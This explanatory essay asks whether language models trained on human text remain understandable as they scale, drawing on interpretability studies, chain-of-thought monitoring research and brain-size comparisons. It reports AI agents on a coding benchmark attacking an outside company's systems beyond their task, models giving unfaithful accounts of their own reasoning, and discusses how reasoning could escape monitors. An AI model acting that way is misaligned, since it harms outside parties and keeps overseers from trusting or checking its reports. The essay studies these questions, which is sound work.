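# Whether large language models trained on human text remain understandable to humans as they scale

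## What would it mean for a large language model to be understandable?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do programs that write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The rules a model uses to answer a question come from training rather than from a programmer, and they are stored as billions of numbers.

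The model's output, though, is ordinary language, learned from text people wrote for one another. This has encouraged the hope that systems that work through human language might be easier to understand than other kinds of AI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, states this hope cautiously and then lists several ways it could fail. A stronger version, the human-text argument, holds that models trained on human communication will stay understandable as they grow, because they use human language and human concepts. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on what "understandable" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

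### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but becomes 27 tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). In English, a token is usually close to a whole word because so much of the training text is in English.

Given the tokens so far, the model returns a probability for each token that might come next. After "So long and thanks for", the textbook's example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. A program picks one of the candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to generate everything the model writes. If the program picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

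The network computes probabilities from text by turning each token into a list of numbers and passing the lists through a series of layers. Each layer does many multiplications and additions and passes its results to the next. Parameters are the numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever text comes in. Activations are the numbers the network computes while producing a particular answer, so they differ from one text to the next. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something, such as a place, a tone or a grammatical role. Researchers look for features because the individual units of a network mostly respond to several unrelated things.

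The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts the number of repetitions in the trillions. The adjustments depend on how good the prediction is, not on how the network reached it, so if some odd route through the layers predicts the next token well, training will strengthen it.

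A newly pretrained model continues text, which is not always helpful. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a GPT model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore train the model further, first on instructions paired with good responses, and then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has picked the one they prefer. In both stages, the model still learns from human language or from judgments of it.

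In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model instead gets a problem whose answer a program can check, writes a response, and receives a reward if the answer is right. The reward doesn't depend on the words leading up to the answer, so training favors some of those words over others only because they lead to right answers more often.

The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Writing it lets the model carry out longer computations. While the network computes one token, information can only travel up the layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence. Each written token is fed back into the first layer, so the model can continue from an intermediate result. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of steps in a transformer, the standard design of language models, has to pass through the written text at some point.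 They also note that reinforcement learning treats the chain of thought much as it treats activations, shaping it through the answers it leads to rather than grading it directly.

### What grows when a model scales

Developers can scale a model by giving it more parameters, more text, or more computation during training, and people often conflate these. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Model families now range from under a billion parameters to many trillions, according to Jurafsky and Martin. People like to compare the number of synapses in a brain with a model's parameter count, which is only one measure of its scale.

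Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that, for a fixed amount of computation, the best number of parameters and the best number of training tokens both grow about as the square root of that amount. With a hundred times the computation, the best model therefore has about ten times the parameters and is trained on about ten times the text. Developers often train a smaller model for longer instead, because a big model costs more each time somebody uses it. They can also use the extra computation for reinforcement learning, which may make the model much better at solving problems without adding parameters. A claim that "larger" models are harder to understand could therefore refer to models with more parameters, more training text or more computation.

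The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is perplexity. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, multiply these together, take the *N*th root for a text of *N* tokens, and invert the result:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

For the two tokens "all the" in the example above, the perplexity is (0.44 × 0.77)^(−1/2), or about 1.72. Loosely, the model's uncertainty at each step was equivalent to a choice among 1.72 equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. A model that had given "all" a probability of only 0.22 would score about 2.43, and one that was certain of the right token every time would score 1. But perplexity depends only on the model's output probabilities, so two models could have the same perplexity and produce it by quite different computations, only one of which a person could follow.

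### Readable, faithful, interpretable

Adding two-digit numbers is enough to show that "understandable" has more than one meaning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59, in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had arrived at that, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones to make 15, carry the 1, add the tens to make 9.

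That reply is readable, meaning that a person can follow its words. A reader can check this from the text alone, without looking inside the model. Even text that looks like English is not quite guaranteed to be readable. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model could in principle use familiar tokens with meanings of its own that nobody could decode. They think current models mostly don't, because pretraining leaves them with a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do.

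The model's reply that it carried the 1 is not faithful, though, because it does not reflect what produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel routes to the sum, neither of which involved carrying. On one, features for the rough size of the two numbers led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the other, features for the last digits led to something like a lookup entry, "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and from there to "the sum ends in 5". The network combined the two results to produce 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. They traced the same features in the conversation where the model went on to describe carrying the 1.

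They also had evidence that the lookup entry affects the model's predictions. It was active in a list of scientific citations, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal, counting from 1959. When the researchers swapped the entry for "ending in 9 plus ending in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the study, suggests that the model gave the school method for a sum it did another way because it learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition from the many explanations in its training text. But that text contains no instructions for adding inside a neural network, so training had to find a method by trial and correction. If this is right, there is no reason to think the mismatch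 is limited to arithmetic.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with correctness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* helps here by treating it as a question of routes.

In that 2026 paper's scheme, reasoning is faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the written text. It is unfaithful if the prompt can affect the answer without going through the text, so that the text could have been different without changing the answer. Faithful reasoning does not have to be correct, and the instructions for human annotators in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) accordingly count reasoning as faithful even when some steps contain errors. If Haiku had written that 6 + 9 makes 14, carried the 1 and answered 94 as a result, its written reasoning would have been faithful but wrong.

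A model can also describe itself correctly without inspecting its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model, but may do so only because it was trained to. Similarly, a model that did carry digits might say so only because textbooks describe that method.

The Haiku case may not apply to chains of thought. Haiku explained its answer after giving it, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and later tokens can draw on it. "Carry the 1" might be part of the calculation if a model writes it before answering and a fiction if it writes it afterwards.

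*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examines that second situation in Olmo-3 7B, whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. Dalton had the model work through additions in writing, then blocked its access to chosen written steps and measured how much its later predictions changed. Steps that applied a carry mattered more in the versions that had preference training or reinforcement learning than in the version that had only instruction training. Chains of thought from the final version also led to more correct answers, whichever version read them. This suggests that the model can rely partly on its written carrying to compute the sum. However, Dalton's measure counts any change in the predictions, whether it makes them better or worse, and the version with preference training but not reinforcement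 learning was similarly sensitive to the carry steps without a comparable gain in accuracy.

Even when a chain of thought contributes to a model's answer, reading it may not reveal which parts contributed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a competition geometry problem, in which a model twice stops to consider whether it has made a mistake. The two passages read much alike. The researchers restarted the model many times from each point and estimated that the first passage left its chance of reaching its eventual answer unchanged, while the second, which turned up a sign error, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Readability and faithfulness are still related. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training aimed only at faithfulness also made the reasoning somewhat easier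 to read.

The remaining meaning is interpretability, the extent to which a person can follow the computation inside the network, regardless of what the model writes. People who have the model can read every parameter and record every activation. As Quanta Magazine observes, this is more access than any neuroscientist has to a brain, but it still does not explain the computation.

By this standard, the addition example is a modest success. The model's account of its arithmetic was unfaithful, but a person can follow what the network did, and parts of it are familiar, since many people also know one-digit sums by heart and estimate the size of a total. A model can therefore be readable and partly interpretable while what it writes about itself is false. A chain of thought could also faithfully give the main steps of an argument while nobody can say how the network gets from one step to the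 next.

To trace how a model processes a given prompt, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute network built from 30 million features, used it to map which features acted on which, and then checked parts of the map by altering features in the real model. They report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of the mechanism. They also concede that the notion of a feature remains fuzzy. In 2025 Anthropic said that analyzing a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

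An explanation of one model's arithmetic also does not carry over to the next. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes models with largely independent circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, and with carries apparently handled elsewhere. In Olmo-3, Dalton could train a simple classifier to read the carry from the activations, but when he altered the activations to flip the carry, the answer rarely changed as it should have. One technique produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 test cases for the final model, and another never did. The carry may be spread across the network in a form the techniques miss, or they may have intervened in the wrong place; his results do not show which. Either way, finding information in a network does not establish how the network uses it.

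Another question is how much of a network's activity could be put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identifies a set of internal patterns in Claude, each tied to a word, that the model can report on when asked. These patterns account for less than a tenth of its internal activity, and Claude mostly produces fluent grammar and recalls simple facts without them.

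## Why might training on human text keep a model understandable?

The human-text argument mostly turns up in pieces, in essays about something else. Put together, the pieces make five steps:

1. People write text so that other people will understand it.
2. To predict such text well, a model has to learn the concepts and the reasoning that people put into it.
3. Once it has learned them, the model will use them for its own work, such as solving a problem or making a plan.
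4. People can therefore follow what the model does.
5. More capable models have learned human concepts and reasoning more thoroughly, so people will be able to follow them at least as well.

These steps support different senses of "understandable". The first gives some reason to expect readable output, whatever happens inside the network, because a model that continues the kind of text people write for readers will tend to produce more of it. The second bears on interpretability, because if prediction forces a network to learn human concepts, researchers should find features in it that they recognize. To follow the computation, they also need the third step, that the network uses those features when it solves a problem.

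Faithfulness also depends on the third step, and on an assumption the argument leaves out, that the model writes down the reasoning it actually used. A model might reason with human concepts and still write down a different piece of human reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, could explain the school method of addition but added 36 and 59 in another way. "People can follow what the model does" therefore combines three conclusions, and the fifth step could be true of one and false of the others. The clear English that chatbots write is evidence only for readability.

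### Who has argued for it, and how far

*On the future of language models* (Cotton-Barratt, 2023) presents the early steps of this argument sympathetically, though Cotton-Barratt notes that he does not work directly with such models. He argues that most machine learning tries to reproduce the human ability to learn, while language models "emulate humanity's collective intelligence". They seem to know a lot because people have written a lot down. Since people build concepts and make explicit arguments in language, a system that approximates human writing might reproduce much of that intelligence. He adds that it might do so without learning the way people do, so he is claiming only that the model's output resembles people's, and leaves open whether its internal workings do.

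On transparency, he relies less on the training text than on how developers put a system together. Suppose they give a model its goal in a written prompt, have it write out plans and criticisms of those plans, and feed these back to it as further prompts. Then "we have read-access to all of the system's conscious thoughts", though he adds that we don't have access to the process that produces them. Much of the work passes through readable text, but the network itself may still be hard to understand. He is much less hopeful about a system that developers have trained heavily for results, because it might have reason to misrepresent its own thoughts.

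In *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (2023), Fabien Roger proposed that the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks would be built around language models, that these models could not find an effective plan to defeat humanity while computing a single token, and that they would solve complex tasks by writing English. He put the chance that all three claims are true at about 20%, assuming such systems arrive before 2030.

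Roger's case for written reasoning starts from the limit on how many steps a network can take in sequence. A network with 100 layers gets roughly 100 sequential steps for each token. If it writes 4,000 tokens, and only one in ten holds a useful intermediate result, it gets 400 times as many steps, or 40,000. Roger guessed that a plan to defeat humanity would take more than 2,000 steps and that no model before 2030 would have 2,000 layers. If so, a model making such a plan before 2030 would have to put some of it into text.

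That explains why a model would write, but not why it would avoid a private code. Roger expected it to use English, by which he meant any language with a lot of human text, because pretraining has already given the network the machinery to read, write and reason in it. A better code might exist, since English uses a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens rather inefficiently. But the network would have to build new machinery for it, and training by reward would give little help along the way, because a half-built private language earns no reward. He also expected a model trained only on human text not to hide anything crucial in its writing, because it writes what people would have written.

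This is probably the best support anyone has offered for the third step. The model already has human concepts, so it will use them until replacing them brings enough benefit to justify the change. Roger thought the hypothesis could easily fail if reinforcement learning with enough computation turned out stronger than he expected. Even in his good case, he counted a model's reasoning as English if it was "at least a little bit" English, and he allowed that the text might carry information no person could read, which is why he called such thoughts translucent.

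Roger also thought it did not matter much if a model's reasoning was unfaithful on easy tasks, with skipped steps or made-up explanations, as long as the model could not do dangerous tasks without writing down some of the relevant steps. This is little help to someone who wants to know why a model turned down a loan application, because the model may be able to make that decision within the computation of a single token.

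Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, recalls that each GPT model was more capable and harder to understand than the one before, until chains of thought reversed the trend "almost by accident". Models could then improve by thinking longer instead of growing larger, and people could read the extra thinking. If that is right, readability improved because models used computation differently, which gives no reason to expect a network with more parameters to be easier to follow.

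### What is in the text besides the message

The first step is true of letters and textbooks, but not of plenty of other training text, such as server logs, error reports, tables of measurements and genetic sequences. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's essay gave the example of a network with the same design as a language model, trained only on the output of one type of weather station. It would learn to predict the stations' next output, with an accuracy that has little to do with how well people can predict it. The commenter added that a language model's predictions of logs and genetic sequences don't particularly resemble human performance either.

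The comment counts against the view that a language model is humanlike by nature, since nothing in the network's design inclines it towards human concepts. But it also supports the idea that the data shape what the network learns, and most of a language model's data come from people. The human-text argument can still hold despite the weather station example if it is limited to the parts of the training text that people wrote, and to the work a model does with what it learned from those parts.

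Even clear text contains more than its writer meant to say. Roger remarks that people include most of the information in their text unconsciously. A spelling habit can reveal where a writer went to school, and a choice of adverb may suggest that the writer is about to disagree with somebody. Human readers focus on the message and miss most of these cues, but each one helps a network trained to predict the next token. Cotton-Barratt expects an ideal predictor that is far into a document to make complex inferences about the writer's psychology. So a model can learn a good deal from clear text that human readers don't notice.

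### Predicting text can take more than writing it

The second step is that good prediction requires the concepts and reasoning behind the text. One objection is that it may require more than that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), using "GPT" to mean such language models in general. He was responding to people who thought that a model trained on human text could never become smarter than the humans who wrote it.

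One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. A person can write the line "2021, 43, 47" by picking 43 and 47 and multiplying them. A model predicting the line from left to right is given 2021 and has to factor it to get 43, after which it can get 47 by division. With large primes, factoring is far harder than multiplying, and Yudkowsky didn't expect any GPT to manage it. He only wanted to show that a predictor may need abilities that the writer did not.

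Suppose the results section of a scientific paper reports that doses of 0, 10, 20 and 40 milligrams of a drug lowered blood pressure by 1.2, 4.8, 7.1 and 7.4 points. The author copied the last number from a spreadsheet, but a model has to predict it. If the model has learned only what such tables look like, it might spread its probability evenly over a hundred values and give 7.4 a probability of 0.01. If it has learned that a drug's effect tends to level off as the dose rises, it might consider only ten values likely and give 7.4 a probability of 0.1. Counting the entry as a single token, the model's perplexity on it falls from 100 to 10.

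The author might have guessed about as well before the trial. But training continues past that point. Suppose the network learns another regularity, perhaps in the drug's chemistry or in how this laboratory chooses its patients, and gives 7.4 a probability of 0.25. Its perplexity on the entry drops to 4, and training strengthens whatever produced the improvement, whether or not anyone has a name for it. Part of the last digit is unpredictable noise, so the improvement must stop eventually, but there is no reason for it to stop exactly at the limit of the author's knowledge.

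Yudkowsky borrows an image from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which text is the "shadow" of whatever caused it. On this view, a model that gets better at predicting text is also learning to predict those causes. People often take this as support for the idea that language models understand what they read. It does support the idea that models learn human concepts, because writers' concepts are among the causes of a text. But the causes of a paper on a drug trial also include the drug, the patients and the laboratory, along with whatever the researchers failed to understand about them. Once a model has learned what the researchers knew, it can only get better at predicting the table of results by learning something they didn't know. This counts against the hope that more capable models will simply know human concepts more thoroughly.

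Yudkowsky went further and concluded that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do, since predicting human text is both different from being a human and harder. Commenters on his post disputed this conclusion, with some success. One pointed out that brains also predict, and that predicting every signal from a human retina would be as hard as predicting every word on the internet. Comparing the difficulty of the two tasks only makes sense once someone specifies how well each must be done. People do the human task well enough to live but couldn't predict text as well as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 would fail at the human task. Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant to compare the two tasks at perfect performance. He meant to reject the claim that imitating human text can't produce abilities humans lack.

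Training on human text does not limit a model to human ability, but that leaves open how a model surpasses the people it learned from. It could do so with familiar concepts, by applying them faster and to more cases than any pharmacologist, for example, has time for. One commenter observed that whether models think differently from people should depend on whether the training task is different, and hardly at all on whether it is harder.

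In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next piece of sense data. If so, the fact that a model predicts human text is a poor reason to think it either alien or human.

A further comment on Yudkowsky's post seems to me the most useful for the question of scale.

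The commenter suggested that networks may mostly learn to represent "the same obvious things that the brain learns", until scaling makes them capable of more than imitating the thoughts and feelings of everyone alive. On this view, the second step could hold for every model examined so far and fail for a larger one. The commenter called this an empirical question for interpretability and neuroscience.

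### The same words by another route

The third step requires a model that has learned human concepts from human text to also use them roughly as people do, and the way models predict text makes that doubtful. An author may spend a day researching and revising a page. In pretraining, the network is given only the finished page and must predict each token in one pass through its layers, which Yudkowsky put at perhaps 200 sequential steps for GPT-4. That is too few to repeat the author's drafting, so the network needs shortcuts to predict the page well. The page doesn't describe these shortcuts because the author never used them.

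Training on human text could leave a model with a strange mixture of abilities, because writing like an average person may require abilities that no average person has. In the online discussion *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu and habryka considered whether a model would have to reach human level internally before its output began to match human writing. Habryka predicted that it would develop many "vastly superhuman" capabilities, such as remembering far more facts than any person and being skilled at next-token prediction.

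A model that writes a chain of thought can draft, check and start again, so the way it reaches an answer can look much more like the way a human author does. This removes part of the difficulty of understanding the model, but the network still computes each token of the draft using whatever shortcuts it learned in pretraining.

Yudkowsky's comparison with acting also raises a problem for faithfulness. Human text is full of mistakes, and a model learns to predict those too. He imagines an actress who knows someone well enough to predict that person's errors and reproduce them on stage. Her performance shows how the character thinks but reveals very little about her own thinking. Similarly, a model that can compute the right product and has learned the usual slips is better able to predict a pupil's worked answer containing "7 × 8 = 54", but the predicted text will show only the slip. If a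 chain of thought is partly a prediction of how a person would reason aloud, the fact that it sounds human is weak evidence about the computation behind it. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 fits this description fairly well.

None of this disproves the third step. Roger's point still stands, and a model can't get a long calculation right by only acting out the reasoning, because its written steps have to contain results that later steps can use. The third step is most plausible for long, difficult tasks that the model has to work through in text, and least plausible for short tasks that it can do inside the network.

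### Can people follow whatever is made of human concepts?

People usually accept the fourth step of the argument too quickly. Human text includes algebraic geometry papers that only a few dozen people can read. Cotton-Barratt's phrase about collective intelligence is relevant because a model that draws on everybody's writing may combine a result from one specialty with a technique from another when no single reader knows both. It might then take several specialists to follow the model's reasoning, even though every concept in it is human.

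The volume of text is also a difficulty. Cotton-Barratt expected an agent that writes out its thoughts to produce a vast number of them, all legible, and hoped that people could automate part of the reading. Roger imagined thousands of copies of a model writing to one another, with an oversight system that summarizes the messages and picks out the passages that matter. People would then understand the system through summaries, and they would need some reason to trust whatever wrote them.

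### Pachocki's alien mind

The two 2023 essays were about models that mostly predicted text. A later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post wrote that the question of what such a model could do already had little practical relevance by 2024, because developers were adding synthetic data and several kinds of further training. Cotton-Barratt had expected pure text prediction to level off somewhere near human ability, but thought that training for results, or elaborate systems of prompts, could take models past that level.

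In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that machine intelligence had started to exceed human intelligence "in transformative ways". *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed", produced by repeating one simple optimization step with a hard-to-imagine amount of computation. The resulting system works through abstract concepts and can simulate aspects of human behavior. Researchers can discover small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in brains, but "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand". Pachocki also writes that as systems become more capable, the results become harder to interpret.

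That last remark nearly contradicts the fifth step. Pachocki is discussing large training runs, which he regards as experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them. One growing difficulty, he explains, is telling exactly how capable a system is as it surpasses people on more tasks while still falling short on others. But a researcher who can't measure a model's abilities might still be able to follow its reasoning on a given problem. Pachocki has seen results that outsiders haven't, but the essay contains no measurements that would separate difficulty in measuring abilities from difficulty in following reasoning.

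His argument from origins is also more careful than the title suggests. He writes that because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, people cannot *assume* that it follows human principles or generalizes from them as a human would. A different process can still arrive at similar concepts, so the origin alone doesn't refute the human-text argument. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who expects a model to apply a human idea to unfamiliar cases as a human would, and the evidence has to come from those cases.

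Pachocki's strongest argument concerns training after pretraining. Some alignment methods try to build on what a model has learned from human text, for example by concentrating it on the well-behaved part of that text. Pachocki considers this fragile because a model whose thoughts seem generally good can, if trained hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, learn "to reason in a motivated way", bending those thoughts until they justify whatever reaches the goal. People do this too, and the words stay readable. But the link between the stated reasons and the action weakens, so a model's reasoning could keep its human vocabulary and still become a worse guide to the model's behavior.

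He has not given up on reading models' reasoning. OpenAI's main method for checking how its models behave in new situations has been to monitor their chains of thought. The theory is that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything there if training rewards only the outcome. But he reports that the company can rely on this less than before, partly because models have become much smarter without written reasoning.

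### What would settle it

The argument that training on human text keeps a model understandable depends on several empirical questions, which can't be settled from the training task alone. As a model's perplexity falls, its expectations might keep moving closer to those of human readers, or they might match them and then diverge. Researchers can test this by comparing the two. They can also look for features in larger models that match human concepts, and intervene on those features to check whether the network uses them to reach its answers or only to predict what people will write.

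When a model has learned a regularity that no author knew, as in the drug trial, whether people can understand the model depends largely on whether they can learn the regularity too. If a pharmacologist could learn it in an afternoon, the model would be understandable even though the idea never appeared in human text. But if the regularity consisted of ten thousand small adjustments with no shorter description, fluent English would do little to explain it. Larger models might be harder to understand for the same reason, since more parameters leave room for more such adjustments.

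Roger bet that English would be too hard to replace, but training for results could still prove him wrong. The model's written language may drift away from ordinary use, or the model may no longer need to write down as much of its reasoning. Developers can measure how much reward training it takes to cause either change.

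## How does the size of a model compare with a human brain, and why would size matter?

Some people expect AI to outgrow human understanding because it will outgrow the human brain. Schwartz (2022), a Harvard physicist, compared their sizes in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, published in *Nature Reviews Physics*. He put the human brain at about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, a cat's at about 10 trillion and a honeybee's at a billion. Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion parameters, which placed it between the bee and the cat. Similar models had had about 100 million parameters a few years earlier, so he estimated that they were growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, they would reach the human figure within a few years and exceed it by the end of the decade.

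In the caption to his chart, Schwartz concludes that any hope of understanding AI will "exponentially fade". He argues that people should no more expect machines to be able to explain things to them than they expect to teach calculus to a cat. He considers the objection that a machine with real understanding should be able to pass it on, much as a good physicist can explain an idea to a child. But a Nobel laureate and a child have the same cognitive capacity on evolutionary timescales, so the physicist's success is little evidence that explanation works across a much wider gap. Schwartz still looks forward to reading papers by machines that solve problems people could not.

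The forecast and the comparison with cats can fail separately, and four years later it is possible to check the forecast.

### The count in 2026

Several developers now publish the sizes of very large models. In October 2026, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the largest model anyone could download in July 2026. Elon Musk has said that Grok 4.5 runs on a model with 1.5 trillion, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*.

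| Brain or model | Synapses or parameters | Share of the human synapse count |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 1 billion | 0.001% |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 0.54% |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1 trillion | 1% |
| Grok 4.5 (2026) | 1.5 trillion | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 2.8% |
| Cat | 10 trillion | 10% |
| Human | 100 trillion | 100% |

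If models had grown tenfold every year from PaLM, one would have 5.4 quadrillion parameters by 2026, or 54 times the human synapse count. Kimi K3 has about five times as many parameters as PaLM, which is growth of roughly 50% a year. A model with a trillion parameters needs to grow a hundredfold to match the human synapse count. This would take two years at Schwartz's rate of tenfold a year, and about twelve at the rate from PaLM to Kimi K3.

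The leading closed laboratories mostly do not publish parameter counts, so the largest models may be missing from the table. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated the sizes of closed models from how many obscure facts they know. He tested 93 models whose sizes are known on questions such as the year a minor journal was founded, fitted a line relating their scores to the logarithm of their size, and used that line to convert the closed models' scores into sizes. The estimates were about 5.3 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 Pro and about 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5.

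These figures are rough. Li's 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 1.7 to 17.1 trillion parameters, and above a trillion the fitted line is based on only two models of known size. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer, so Li treats their estimates as lower bounds. His estimate for Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which he attributes to more frequent refusals. Still, the estimates don't suggest that closed models have grown anywhere near tenfold a year.

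### Why a parameter is not a synapse

People still compare models to brains by size. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a company representative likened parameters to neural connections in the human brain (Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3*). But equal counts would not mean equal complexity. In *On interpretability in AI*, a physicist's reply to Schwartz, Golubeva (2022) recalls work suggesting that it takes a network of several layers to match one synapse, though she was writing from memory and did not know whether neuroscientists agree. She argues more generally that artificial neurons resemble biological ones only loosely, so nobody has shown that a synapse and a parameter are the same unit of computation.

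A synapse also changes with use throughout life, while a parameter keeps its value once training ends. A network reuses the same set of parameters for every token, though the largest models use only a small fraction of them each time. Kimi K3 divides much of its network into 896 blocks called experts and uses 16 of them for any given token, so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Both numbers are well below PaLM's total of 540 billion.

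The most important difference for understanding is probably that researchers can read and change a network's parameters, which they can't do with the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Yet people understand one another fairly well without inspecting each other's synapses, so a large number of connections can't be enough by itself to make a mind incomprehensible.

Models and people differ even more in how much they read. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for two hours a day reads about 11 million words a year, or about 770 million in 70 years, which is roughly a billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens, as much as 33,000 such readers would read in their lifetimes. The model has about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter, whereas the reader has about 100,000 synapses for each token read, because people learn most of what they know from things other than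 text.

This gives the human-text argument some support, since a language model gets far more of its contents from writing than a brain does. But any one person has read only a tiny fraction of that writing, so they may not recognize something in a model even if it came from a human author.

### What the extra parameters hold

Much of a larger model's extra capacity seems to go to storing facts. A model can't work out when a minor journal was founded, so it has to store the date. According to research Li cites, networks can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a trillion parameters could hold at most 250 to 500 gigabytes. In his tests, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the share of obscure questions that a model answered correctly. Newer models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size.

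Reasoning is different because developers have found ways to get the same skill from a tenth as many parameters. Li reports that on common benchmarks, a model with 7 billion parameters from 2026 can match one with 70 billion from 2023.

If that is right, a parameter count is a poor measure of how hard a model is to understand. Storing more obscure dates in a network makes its full description longer but no single part harder to understand, much like adding volumes to an encyclopedia. The smaller 2026 model might even be harder to explain, if its developers saved space by using the same parameters for several purposes. Li measured knowledge, not interpretability, so his results do not settle this.

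Size could still prevent people from understanding a model. The model might have too many parts to inspect, the parts might interact so much that nobody can describe them separately, or some parts might not correspond to any idea people have.

### Too many parts

In 2024 Anthropic extracted about 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet by training a second network to split the model's activations into recurring patterns. If a person took one minute per feature to look at the passages that activate it and note what it seems to stand for, the whole set would take about 567,000 hours. That is about 280 years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

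A company could hire 280 people and finish the labeling in a year, and AI systems can do some of it if people have a way to check their work. But the resulting glossary would give only the apparent meaning of each feature and leave out what the network does with it.

To find that out, researchers have to study how features affect one another, and 34 million features form about 578 trillion pairs. Studying each pair for one minute would take 4.8 billion working years. The features in most pairs presumably have little effect on each other. If only one pair in a million matters, studying those pairs would take about 4,800 working years, but researchers would first have to identify them.

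A researcher can sample 10,000 features at random and estimate quite well what share of all features concern places or people. But if a dangerous behavior depends on a single feature, the sample has about a 0.03% chance of including it.

The same problem arises with text that anyone can read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators could read one agent's written reasoning, in which it acknowledged quite plainly that the attack was outside the intended scope. But there was so much text that the outside investigators had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* recounts.

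### Parts that don't work alone

Researchers often try to find out what a part of a network does by removing it and seeing what changes. This works well if each part has its own job, which isn't always the case.

The first known exception came from GPT-2 Small, a model with about 124 million parameters. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads in its later layers, called Name Movers, copy that name to the output. Attention heads are small units that carry information from one token to another. When researchers remove all three Name Movers, other heads further on change their behavior and partly compensate.

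*Copy Suppression* (2023) measured which heads were responsible. Take a later head *c*, and let *x*<sub>*c*</sub> be its contribution to the right answer before the removal and *y*<sub>*c*</sub> its contribution afterwards. Its share of the repair is then

(*y*<sub>*c*</sub> − *x*<sub>*c*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where the sum covers every component after the Name Movers. Two heads accounted for 39% of the total. Their ordinary job is to hold down a word that earlier layers are about to copy from the text. Without the Name Movers there is less copying to hold down, so these heads ease off and "Mary" recovers some of its lost score. This looks like repair, but nothing in the network has to detect any damage for it to happen.

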